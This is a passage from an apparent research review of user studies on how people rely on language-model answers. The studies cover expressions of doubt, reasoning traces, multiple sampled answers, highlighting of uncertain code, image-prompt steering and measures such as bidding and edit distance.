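Both experiments fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. The passages were part of the evidence, while the explanations were further statements that needed checking. But evidence helps only if people use it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that matched claims in a model's answers about research papers to supporting evidence lowered people's trust in the model (p = 0.015) without measurably changing their reliance on it (p = 0.313). In the data-checking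 study, by contrast, people with explanations trusted the answering AI more and accepted more of its answers.

### How sure the answer sounds

Studies of classifiers usually showed confidence as a number, but a language model can express it in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested the effect of such wording with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of them were wrong. All participants could also search the web. For two groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" of half the answers with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but...").

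| Group | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI without expressions of doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt did not indicate whether an answer was right. First-person doubt still improved people's accuracy, probably because it led them to check other sources. People who were shown first-person doubt reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. When an answer was wrong but sounded certain, they were also more accurate than the group that saw no expressions of doubt, so seeing doubt in some answers may have made them warier of all answers.

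Accuracy was significantly higher than with no expressed doubt only when the model expressed doubt in the first person. But accuracy did not differ significantly between doubt worded with "I" and doubt worded without it, so the evidence that a model should say "I" is weak. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again.

Small differences in wording can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer when they have little other information. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of trivia answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% that began "I'm pretty certain it's". Doubt had a much smaller effect on the Copilot answers, where people in the first-person group agreed with 73% of the doubtful answers and 80% of the others. The full paragraph of supporting text after the doubtful opening may have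 reassured them.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked whether such wording could convey a model's actual confidence. Their 301 participants estimated the probability that a model's answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers measured how well the estimates matched the models' accuracy with the expected calibration error:

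$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The researchers sorted the *N* estimates into *M* bands of similar confidence. *B*ₘ is one band, conf is the average estimate in it, and acc is the share of its answers that were right. Someone who rated every answer at the model's average accuracy would have an error of zero, so they also measured discrimination, the chance that a person gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for guessing).

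The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how confident each explanation sounded and how long it was. People gave higher estimates when explanations sounded more confident and when they were longer. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with long explanations (discrimination of 0.54) than with the shortest responses (0.57).

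To see what would happen if a model's wording always matched its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which it did. People's estimates were more accurate in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were not. Zhang and colleagues found the same with confidence scores in the income experiment. People who doubted the model's answer seldom had a better one. When people in the multiple-choice experiment chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on those questions.

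### Warnings, highlighting and hints

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used the full judge-advisor procedure, with a first answer before the advice. They showed 400 people advice written by GPT-4o on two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photos of jars whose contents people had to count. Some people saw the plain advice. Others saw it with one of three changes:

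- a warning that encouraged people to verify the answer
- highlighting of the words the model was least certain about
- guidance that implied the answer without stating it, so people had to work it out

A participant's first answer is useful to researchers even when the right answer is known. One of the jars contained 403 chickpeas. Advice of 250 would be far too low, but someone who had first guessed 150 would still improve by following it, while someone who had first guessed 390 would do worse. Researchers who judged the advice only by its distance from 403 would count both people as wrong to follow it.

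All three changes were meant to reduce overreliance, but they generally also made people use good advice less. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. The implied answers helped people keep their own correct answers on both tasks but took much longer to read, much like the cognitive forcing functions in the classifier studies. Highlighting had the least effect, perhaps because an improbable word doesn't always indicate a doubtful fact.

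Bo and colleagues also found that people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected advice than after they made the right choice. The study had many participants but only four questions, so its results may depend heavily on those questions.

Other research suggests the warning's success may not be typical. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies have examined them.

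The review also found that all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined whether people checked the information and only two whether they were skeptical of it. If a warning fails, researchers usually can't tell whether people ignored it, took it seriously but didn't check the answer, or checked and missed the mistake.

### Showing the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether reading the trace helps people judge the answer. High school graduates looked at mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew the subjects but could seldom solve the problems.

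Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw the model's reasoning trace. A third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini, similar to what many commercial products show. The last two groups saw explanations by DeepSeek V3, with arguments only for the answer in one group and both for and against it in the other. The column for wrong answers is calculated from the study's other figures.

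| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues found that people who saw the trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often, but wrong answers only about 2 points more often. These figures don't support their conclusion that traces persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. "False trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer.

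The figures also don't establish that traces help people judge answers correctly. Each percentage for right or wrong answers is based on fewer than 100 judgments. The gains in correct judgments with traces (6.6 points) and with arguments on both sides are each only about 1.3 standard errors. Summaries made little difference, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. People also rated traces and summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although the trace is the only one of these texts that the model produced while working out its answer.

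Palod and colleagues recommend showing people arguments on both sides, as the fact-checking study did. In that study, these arguments raised people's accuracy by 21 points when the model's ordinary explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the explanation was right. At those rates, they would improve overall accuracy only if the model were wrong more than 40% of the time. Some of the benefit also came from GPT-3.5 Turbo's failures to argue both sides. It sometimes reached the same verdict twice, which showed people that it had no good case for the other side. People might not get this clue from a newer model that can argue well for either side.

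### Familiar results and new ones

Bansal and colleagues found that explaining a classifier's answers could make people accept more of them, whether right or wrong. Studies of language models have found broadly similar results, but the size of the problem depends on what people would see instead of the explanation. The table shows how much explanations increased agreement with the model, in percentage points. Some figures are calculated from the studies' averages.

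| Study | What the comparison group saw | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | The answer alone | +11 | +5 |
| Palod and colleagues, argument for the answer | The answer alone | +14 | +5 |
| Si and colleagues | The claim alone | +26 | +14 |
| Si and colleagues | Wikipedia passages | +8 | +19 |
| Irons and colleagues | Three passages | +14 | +40 |
| Irons and colleagues | The full article | +7 | +33 |

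Explanations increased agreement with right answers more than with wrong ones when compared with no supporting information, so people may have learned something from them. But compared with the original text, explanations mainly increased agreement with wrong answers. A developer who replaces the original text with a fluent explanation could therefore make mistakes much harder to catch, even though the explanation might be better than nothing. The table has only four studies, and none made all of these comparisons on the same questions.

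People sometimes use a language model's answers instead of doing their own research. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment, people without AI reported searching the web themselves for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. The people who saw these answers were less accurate and took longer. Classifier studies rarely let people look things up, so they could not have detected these effects.

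### Hard questions and frequent errors

These experiments did not cover open-ended uses, such as the personal decisions that *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) discusses. Participants usually saw one fixed response and could not reply. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used AI models to identify medical conditions. These users did worse than the models alone and no better than people who used their usual sources, so some failures may arise in the conversation between user and model.

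The questions were also unusually hard, so people had little knowledge of their own to check the answer against. Bo and colleagues argue that showing people the answer immediately artificially increases overreliance, although chatbot users often see the answer first too.

The largest obstacle to generalizing is how often the models were wrong.

| Study | Model | Wrong answers | Where the wrong answers came from |
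|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | 22% | The model's own mistakes |
| Kim and colleagues, 2024 | Copilot in Bing, 2023 | 50% | The model's own mistakes |
| Steyvers and colleagues | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini | 37% to 50% | The model's own mistakes |
| Bo and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024 | Varied at random | Written for the study |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, 2024 | 50% | Written for the study |
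| Irons and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B, 2026 | 30% | Written for the study |
| Palod and colleagues | DeepSeek R1, 2026 | 50% | The model's own mistakes |

Current models are wrong much less often on questions like these. GPT-OSS 20B made no mistakes when Irons and colleagues first had it extract their data, so they had to ask it for plausible but incorrect answers. Mistakes made on request may differ from natural ones. For example, GPT-4o may have contradicted itself about Brazil because the researchers had asked it to defend a false claim while it had the correct populations available.

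The error rate can also change which design looks best. The next table shows how often people in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment would have been right if Theta had been wrong only 5% of the time, assuming they behaved the same way.

| Theta's response | People correct, 50% of answers wrong | People correct, 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Answer and explanation | 47.7% | 75.2% |
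| Answer and sources | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 51.5% | 77.1% |

People do best with sources alone when half the answers are wrong, but they do better with either format that includes explanations when errors are rare, because rejecting right answers then lowers their accuracy more. The results of the data-checking study shift in the same way. If 5% of the answers were wrong, people would judge about 95% correctly with explanations, 90% with the full article and 84% with passages. But they would also accept about 30 wrong answers per 1,000 with explanations, compared with 13 with the full article and 10 with passages. Explanations would be the better choice for trivia but possibly not for medical records, where one missed error can do more harm than many unnecessary checks.

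These calculations assume that people would behave the same way with a more reliable model. They might well check less if they rarely found a mistake, which would make them less likely to catch the remaining errors. None of the seven studies varied the error rate to test this. Such a test would also need many questions per participant. With eight questions and a 5% error rate, about two thirds of participants would never see a wrong answer, and showing each person four wrong answers on average would take 80 questions.

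## Experiments with varying answers, code and images

The experiments on factual questions showed each person one fixed answer that was either right or wrong. Fewer studies examine answers that change from run to run, code that is only partly right, or images. Their methods differ widely, and few measure reliance directly.

### One answer or ten

Chatbots usually show a single response, so users don't see how much responses to the same question can vary. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested whether seeing this variation changes people's trust. Their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, each worked on one of four questions: who invented the light bulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and why, a logic puzzle, or how to keep a healthy work-life balance. Participants first answered their question themselves,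 then read GPT-4's responses in three formats: one answer, ten answers, and another ten with similar sentences highlighted in the same color.

Questionnaires on trust, workload and how human the system seemed showed no significant differences between the formats. With 19 participants, the study was unlikely to detect anything but a large effect. Everyone also saw all three formats for the same question, so people who saw the ten answers first already knew how much the answers varied when they rated the single one.

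The interviews were more informative. Several people treated agreement among the ten answers as a sign of accuracy. One, who kept getting the same main answer about Jupiter, said, "I wouldn't even check Google." Someone who saw conflicting solutions to the puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". But a participant with the light-bulb question thought the variety showed that the model was "really knowledgeable", whether or not all of its facts were true. Another, who had asked for advice, trusted ten answers more because they always included something to approve of. That is a poor reason for trust, because people who see more answers are more likely to find one that confirms what they already thought.

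### Passages that contradict each other

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment with a single question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? The 252 participants gave their own answer and then read one, two or three passages written with ChatGPT. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Participants then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's abilities.

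Lee and colleagues report that people thought less of the AI when its passages conflicted but understood the passages better, especially if they read two. They suggest that the conflict made people read more carefully.

The evidence for better comprehension is weak. Average scores were similar with and without conflict, and the benefit appeared only after a statistical adjustment for the share of passages that were right. Two passages conflict exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so no adjustment can separate the effect of conflict from the effect of that share. With three passages, comprehension did not differ significantly between sets with two right passages and one wrong one and sets where all three were right. The scores also depended on whether the passages were right, so someone who read two passages wrongly naming Germany and answered "Germany" lost a point despite having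 understood them. Conflict made no significant difference on the one question whose answer was the same in every passage.

Whether people kept their first answers is easier to interpret. The table combines the study's groups and includes only people whose first answer differed from the answer in most of their passages.

| Passages | Started wrong, switched to a right majority | Started right, switched to a wrong majority |
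|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agree | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three, with one dissenting | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed, nearly everyone followed them, whether the passages were right or wrong. A dissenting passage made people less likely to switch, by about the same amount in both columns. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, relative self-reliance rose from 5% to 31%, while relative AI reliance fell from 95% to 71%. People became more cautious but no better at telling when they should be. These figures rest on small numbers, and the study has no such figures for two conflicting passages, because those have no majority.

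Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. They based this partly on a simulation that reweighted their data to represent models of different accuracy. In the simulation, two passages gave better comprehension scores than one at every accuracy level, and the advantage grew as accuracy rose. Contradictions between passages can't explain that growth, since accurate models rarely contradict themselves. People may have learned more from reading the same facts twice.

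### When agreement is evidence

The logic puzzle from the ten-answer study shows how a majority of answers can mislead. Olive has a sister, and Keira and Clarissa have brothers. Keira is the eldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The question is which of them has an elder brother. The answer must be Clarissa, but in one set of ten GPT-4 answers, eight began by naming Keira. Some of the eight then contradicted themselves, so a careful reader could have noticed the problem, but someone who chose the most common name would have been wrong.

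Running a model again draws another answer from the same probability distribution. Agreement between runs therefore shows how likely the model is to give an answer. It is evidence that the answer is right only if the answers the model gives most often tend to be right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. On 80 of them, it gives the right answer in 90% of runs. The other 20 involve a misconception it has learned, and it gives the right answer in only 10% of runs. Overall, a single answer is right 74% of the time. The table shows how likely an answer is to be right when every run gives the same one, both for this model and for an imaginary model that has a 74% chance of being right on every question.

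| Number of matching answers | 74% chance on every question | Misconceptions on 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 89% | 79% |
| 3 | 96% | 80% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

For the model with misconceptions, agreement rules out most of the occasional errors but none of the ones the model makes consistently, so ten matching answers are no better evidence than three. A user can't tell from the answers alone which column applies. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if a question has one right answer and two responses conflict, at least one is wrong.

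Runs also share the same input text. When summarizing the invented medical record, the model gave the outdated metformin dose with a probability of 0.60 because an old letter in the record contained it, so most of a large batch of summaries would repeat that dose. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures the same problem in debates on ethics questions between three copies of a model. Giving one copy a false fact lowered accuracy by 15.8 percentage points, and giving it to all three lowered accuracy by 32.5.

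Agreement is still useful when mistakes vary from run to run. *Improving LLM Generations via Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement* (2024) reports that comparing the details of several sampled responses made generated biographies more accurate. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* instead combines answers from different models, whose strengths may complement each other. That should help with errors that only one model makes, but probably less with errors that several models learned from the same sources, and not at all with errors from an outdated letter that all of them read.

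An interface that shows ten matching answers could increase overreliance on the mistakes a model makes most consistently. To test this, researchers would need many questions, including some that the model occasionally gets wrong and some to which it repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Lee and colleagues used one question, and each participant in the study by Swoopes and colleagues saw one.

### Several readings of a poem

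Two readings of a poem can differ and both be good, so disagreement doesn't mean that one is wrong. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) had 400 people interpret three poems. For each poem, participants picked out features such as a striking phrase and explained their effect. Some worked alone, some saw one reading by GPT-4o, and some had three readings, one already displayed and two they could open by clicking buttons. Trained graders who had studied English scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

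People's interpretations of a poem averaged 1.65 for quality when they worked alone, 2.52 with one AI reading and 2.25 with three. One reading also increased their enjoyment and confidence in interpreting the poem. Three readings increased neither, and lowered the confidence of people who had taken a college humanities course. One participant described the AI as "a threat that I had to do better than".

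Some of the improvement in quality came from people copying the AI. GPT-4o's readings scored 4.00, and about 15% of the responses from people who saw a single reading were identical to it. Without those responses, that group's average would be about 2.32, so copying accounts for roughly a quarter of the gain. The remaining responses were still better than those of people working alone, even though people said they had not used the AI in 54.8% of cases. They may have learned what a good reading looks like without feeling that they had used the AI.

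The reason three readings did worse than one is less clear. Zhi and colleagues suggest that several polished readings discouraged people or left them with nothing to add. But in 42% of cases, people with three readings opened only the one on display, and those responses scored just 1.91. The extra buttons may have put people off, or people who didn't click may have been less interested in the task. GPT-4o also wrote the three readings from a different prompt, so the one on display may have been less helpful than the single reading.

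This experiment can't measure appropriate reliance, because there was no wrong interpretation to reject. The share of text that people copied measures reliance without an answer key, but it doesn't show whether the copying was a mistake. Copying produced the best scores and the least enjoyment, so whether it is a good choice depends on whether someone reads poems for a grade or for pleasure.

### Highlighting doubtful code

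When an output is partly right, the user needs to know which parts to check. The programmers in Sun and colleagues' workshops liked the idea of marking uncertain lines but asked what the uncertainty would be about. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two possible meanings of such marks.

One highlighting method used generation probability, the chance the model gave each token as it wrote the code. The other used the chance that a programmer would need to change the token. To estimate that, the researchers had nine programmers correct code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model, with six working on each task. The researchers highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited. They set the cutoffs so that both methods highlighted about 200 characters over three tasks.

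Thirty other programmers then corrected the same code. Each did one task without highlights and one with each kind of highlight, with ten minutes per task. Small automatic checks called unit tests showed whether the corrected code worked.

| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
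| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Same tokens left unchanged by people without highlights | – | 76.8% | 53.5% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers worked faster when likely edits were highlighted than when low-probability tokens were (p = 0.003). The advantage over no highlights was less certain (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed were not significant (p = 0.145). The time limit may have hidden some of the benefit, since 70% of people in the other two conditions ran out of time, compared with 44% of those who saw likely edits.

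Generation probability did badly because it measures how predictable a token is, not whether it is correct. If a model is equally likely to name a variable "total", "count" or "result", each name gets a probability of about a third, although all three would work. A common mistake can get a high probability. In one task, Codex's code for converting a number to base 7 wrongly added a "0" to every result. The edit-based method highlighted only that "0", while generation probability highlighted correct words such as "if", "else" and "return".

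The edit-based highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code with unit tests to guide them, so they were close to an answer key, which a real tool would lack. The study shows that accurate highlights of likely errors would probably be useful, but not that a system could produce them for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest learning them from large records of programmers' edits.

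Good highlights could also make people careless about the rest of the code. In the base 7 task, deleting the "0" satisfied the unit tests but left the code wrong in a rare case. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted code with this fault, as did three of ten with the other highlights and two of eleven with none. The highlights didn't clearly make the mistake more common, but among the people who made it, those with edit-based highlights submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for those with the other highlights and 7.5 for those with none. Microsoft's *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, a design guide that uses this study as an example, warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

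The study also shows how to avoid scoring a whole output as accepted or rejected. It recorded which of the model's tokens people kept, and used unit tests to measure separately whether the result worked. For prose, which has no unit tests, a human would need to judge the result.

### Steering toward a picture

Nobody can predict a generated picture pixel by pixel, but researchers can reverse the simulation test by showing people an output and asking them to find an input that produces it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) did this with ten image generators in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*. They showed each participant a picture sampled from a model and gave them five attempts to prompt the same model to reproduce it.

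Using a picture from the same model separates two reasons why a user may not get what they want:

$$r^*_X-r(h)=\underbrace{(r^*_X-r^*_S)}_{\text{producibility gap}}+\underbrace{(r^*_S-r(h))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Here *r* measures how well a picture meets the user's goal, and *h* is the picture the user ends up with. The best score over all conceivable pictures is *r*\**ₓ*, and the best score over pictures the model can make is *r*\**ₛ*. The model has already made the target, so the producibility gap between these two scores is zero, and any shortfall in the score of *h* comes from steering.

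The 277 participants worked on 554 targets, and other people judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth picture was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Poor descriptions explain only part of these results, because for 54% of first attempts, judges thought the prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model had made from it.

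Even the modest improvement was partly luck, because anyone who makes several attempts will probably get one that beats the first. Vafa and colleagues measured this by having a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the pictures. With the same number of attempts as people had, the rewrites achieved 52% of people's improvement from first attempt to best. With 20 attempts, they achieved 87%. The rewrites serve as a control, like Hase and Bansal's round without explanations. Without them, researchers could easily have taken all of the improvement as evidence that people were learning how the model responds.

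People did better when they could choose between pictures instead of rewriting prompts. In a second experiment with 500 people and an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, participants wrote one prompt and then repeatedly kept their current picture or picked one of two variations. After the researchers trained the system to suggest useful variations, the last picture was closer to the target than the first one was in 74% of cases, compared with 55% for people who rewrote their prompts. Comparing pictures is easy when the target is visible, though, so someone with only a rough idea in mind might gain less.

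Frequent use may teach people something about prompting. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), participants rated how well generated pictures matched their intentions. With an ordinary system, weekly users of image generators gave an average rating of 19.7 and less frequent users 17.6 (p = 0.059). With a system designed to draw out what the user wants, both groups averaged about 21.8. Some failures are also easy to recognize once a user knows about them. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) identified ten stock pictures that the generator Midjourney tends to return when it can't interpret a prompt, so an experienced user who sees one knows to reword the prompt.

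These studies show how well people can control an image generator. This is related to trust calibration but differs from it, because someone who expects poor pictures and gets them is well calibrated. Researchers could have measured calibration by asking people before each attempt how likely the prompt was to work. The steering figures come from models such as DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and newer generators may follow prompts more closely.

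### Attribution maps and assistants that read images

For image generators, the closest equivalent of highlighted words is a map of where each prompt word affected the picture. *What the DAAM* (2022) builds such maps from cross-attention, the part of the model that links words to regions of the image. For the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table", the map for "apple" should highlight the apple.

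The maps can fail just when a user needs them. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes a prompt for a cat and a frog that produced an image with no frog. The map for "cat" was correct, but the one for "frog" highlighted irrelevant parts of the picture. A user can see that the frog is missing, but less obvious failures could be more misleading.

User tests of these maps provide little evidence so far. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, showed eight people how the maps change over the 30 steps in which Stable Diffusion turns noise into a picture. Participants rated the displays as useful, and most could identify four phases. But the designers had chosen the four phases in advance and marked them on the screen, so the result shows that people could read the display but doesn't establish whether they understood the generator. The study had no comparison group without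 the maps, and it didn't ask participants to predict a picture or find a fault in one. Xiao and Legrady call it a formative pilot and warn that people may mistake the maps for proof of what caused the picture.

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) found that attention maps did not help people predict whether a model would answer a question about a photo correctly. Their predictions were right 57.2% of the time without the maps and 56.9% with them. People expected a right answer whenever the map highlighted the relevant part of the photo, but the model's answer could still be wrong in those cases.

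Current assistants write whole paragraphs about an image, which gives people more to check. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of charts from explainable-AI tools, then asked people how well they felt they understood the charts and how much they trusted them. Such self-reports have been poor guides to what people understand or do. To learn whether people notice when an assistant misreads a chart, researchers would have to include some wrong descriptions, record who acts on them, and vary whether people can see the chart. Having the original text helped people catch errors in written answers, but a chart can mislead the reader as well as the assistant, as the flat-looking line in the kidney example does.

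## Evaluation designs proposed for open-ended use

Standard measures of reliance only work when advice is either right or wrong, so studies of open-ended use need different measures. Ibrahim and colleagues match each difficulty with measures that might overcome it.

| Difficulty | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Long exchanges | How much output people adopt over a session, and how much each turn influences them |
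| Complex, partly right output | Edit distance, similarity of meaning, and acceptance of each component |
| Many different uses | Whether people complete the task and reach their goal, with later follow-up |
| No agreed right answer | People's goals, well-being and later behavior |
| Fluent, persuasive text | Reliance on right and wrong output, and checking, in studies with planted errors |

They propose these measures but do not test them. Other researchers have tried several, and have also used bids, forecasts and questionnaires.

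### Bidding to use the system

People often have to decide whether to give a task to a generative system before they see any output. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured this decision by having 577 US adults bid to use a diagram generator.

Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. For each, they saw a sketch of the intended diagram and a prompt, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, and the failures were all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. For each of eight new diagrams, participants then bid for the chance to write a prompt themselves and earn 50 cents if the tool drew the diagram correctly.

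After each bid, the computer drew a random price. Anyone who bid at least that much paid the price, not their bid, and used the tool. Anyone who bid less paid nothing and could not use it. Suppose someone thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, which makes a turn worth 30 cents. If they bid 40 cents, they may have to pay 35 cents for a turn worth 30. If they bid 20 cents, they may miss the chance to buy it for 25. A low bid never makes the turn cheaper, because the bid does not set the price.

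If all prices from 0 to 50 cents are equally likely, the expected gain from a bid of *b* cents for a turn worth *v* cents is

$$G(b)=\frac{1}{50}\int_0^b (v-x)\,dx=\frac{vb-b^2/2}{50}$$

The average gain is highest when the bid *b* equals the turn's value *v*. The rule rewards honesty only weakly, since for a turn worth 30 cents, an honest bid gains 9 cents on average and a bid ten cents too low or too high gains 8.

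Mean bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who cares only about average winnings would make those bids if they expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%. The tool had succeeded in 90%, 70% and 50% of the demonstrations, so bids fell as errors increased, but by much less than the tool's success rate. This may have been reasonable, because people had to write their own prompts and some may have bid low to avoid losing money. To judge whether the bids were well calibrated, researchers would have to compare them with how often each person's own prompts worked.

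Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to deter people more than failures on hard ones, because a person would find the simple diagrams easy. Mean bids were $0.23 after easy-task errors and $0.25 after hard-task errors, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). In an exploratory analysis, five easy-task errors lowered bids more than five hard-task errors among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI.

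The average bids cannot show whether people learned where the tool fails. If it failed on every simple diagram and succeeded on every complex one, a well-calibrated person would bid low on simple diagrams and high on complex ones, and would do the opposite if the pattern were reversed. With equal numbers of both kinds, the average bid would be the same either way. Similar averages could therefore mean that people learned both patterns perfectly or that they ignored them. Comparing bids on simple and complex diagrams would distinguish these two cases.

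Bidding doesn't require participants to give an initial answer, and it works with a very wide range of outputs. But someone has to decide whether the output earned the reward, which is easy for a diagram that can be compared with a target sketch and hard for career advice. Bids also don't measure whether people would notice a mistake in the output once they had it.

### How much of the output people keep

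For writing and code, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing a person's text with the system's. One way is edit distance, the smallest number of words that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text makes texts of different lengths comparable:

$$\text{share kept}=1-\frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{words in the longer text}}$$

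For example, the doctor's summary from earlier gave the correct date for the next blood test but the wrong metformin dose, 1,000 mg instead of 500 mg.

| System's sentence | Doctor's version | Edit distance | Share kept | Mistake remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "His next blood test is due in June." | The same | 0 | 100% | No, there was none |
| "He takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day." | "He takes 500 mg of metformin twice a day." | 1 | 89% | No |
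| "He takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day." | "Metformin 1,000 mg, two times daily." | 7 | 22% | Yes |

The doctor overrelies only in the last row, which has by far the lowest share kept. In the first row, she rightly keeps every word, because rewriting a correct sentence would waste her time. A measure based on meaning should classify the third version as only a rewording, but it would probably also rate the corrected dose as almost identical to the wrong one.

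Two people who write about the same thing will produce similar texts even if neither influenced the other. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, dealt with this by comparing every participant's writing with the same AI text, whether or not the participant had seen it. The 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and did two tasks, one with AI help and one without. In the analytical task, they judged a character's decision to wait for a friend, and those with AI help received a complete answer. In the creative task, they rewrote the final scene from another character's point of view, and those with AI help received an outline.

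| Similarity to the AI text | Analytical, no AI | Analytical, saw full answer | Creative, no AI | Creative, saw outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.036 |

Seeing the full answer significantly increased similarity in words, structure and tone, while seeing the outline increased only similarity in tone. These scores can be interpreted only by comparison with people who had no AI. Those people scored 0.670 for similarity in meaning to an AI answer they never saw, so a score of 0.707 does not by itself show strong influence.

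The similarity scores don't seem to capture some kinds of influence. After the creative task, 22 people said they had used the outline, compared with 15 who said they had used the full answer in the analytical task. Yet the outline barely changed the measured similarity. Someone can take the order of events from an outline and write every sentence themselves. The study cannot show whether outlines generally affect wording less than full answers do, because each kind of help came with a different task.

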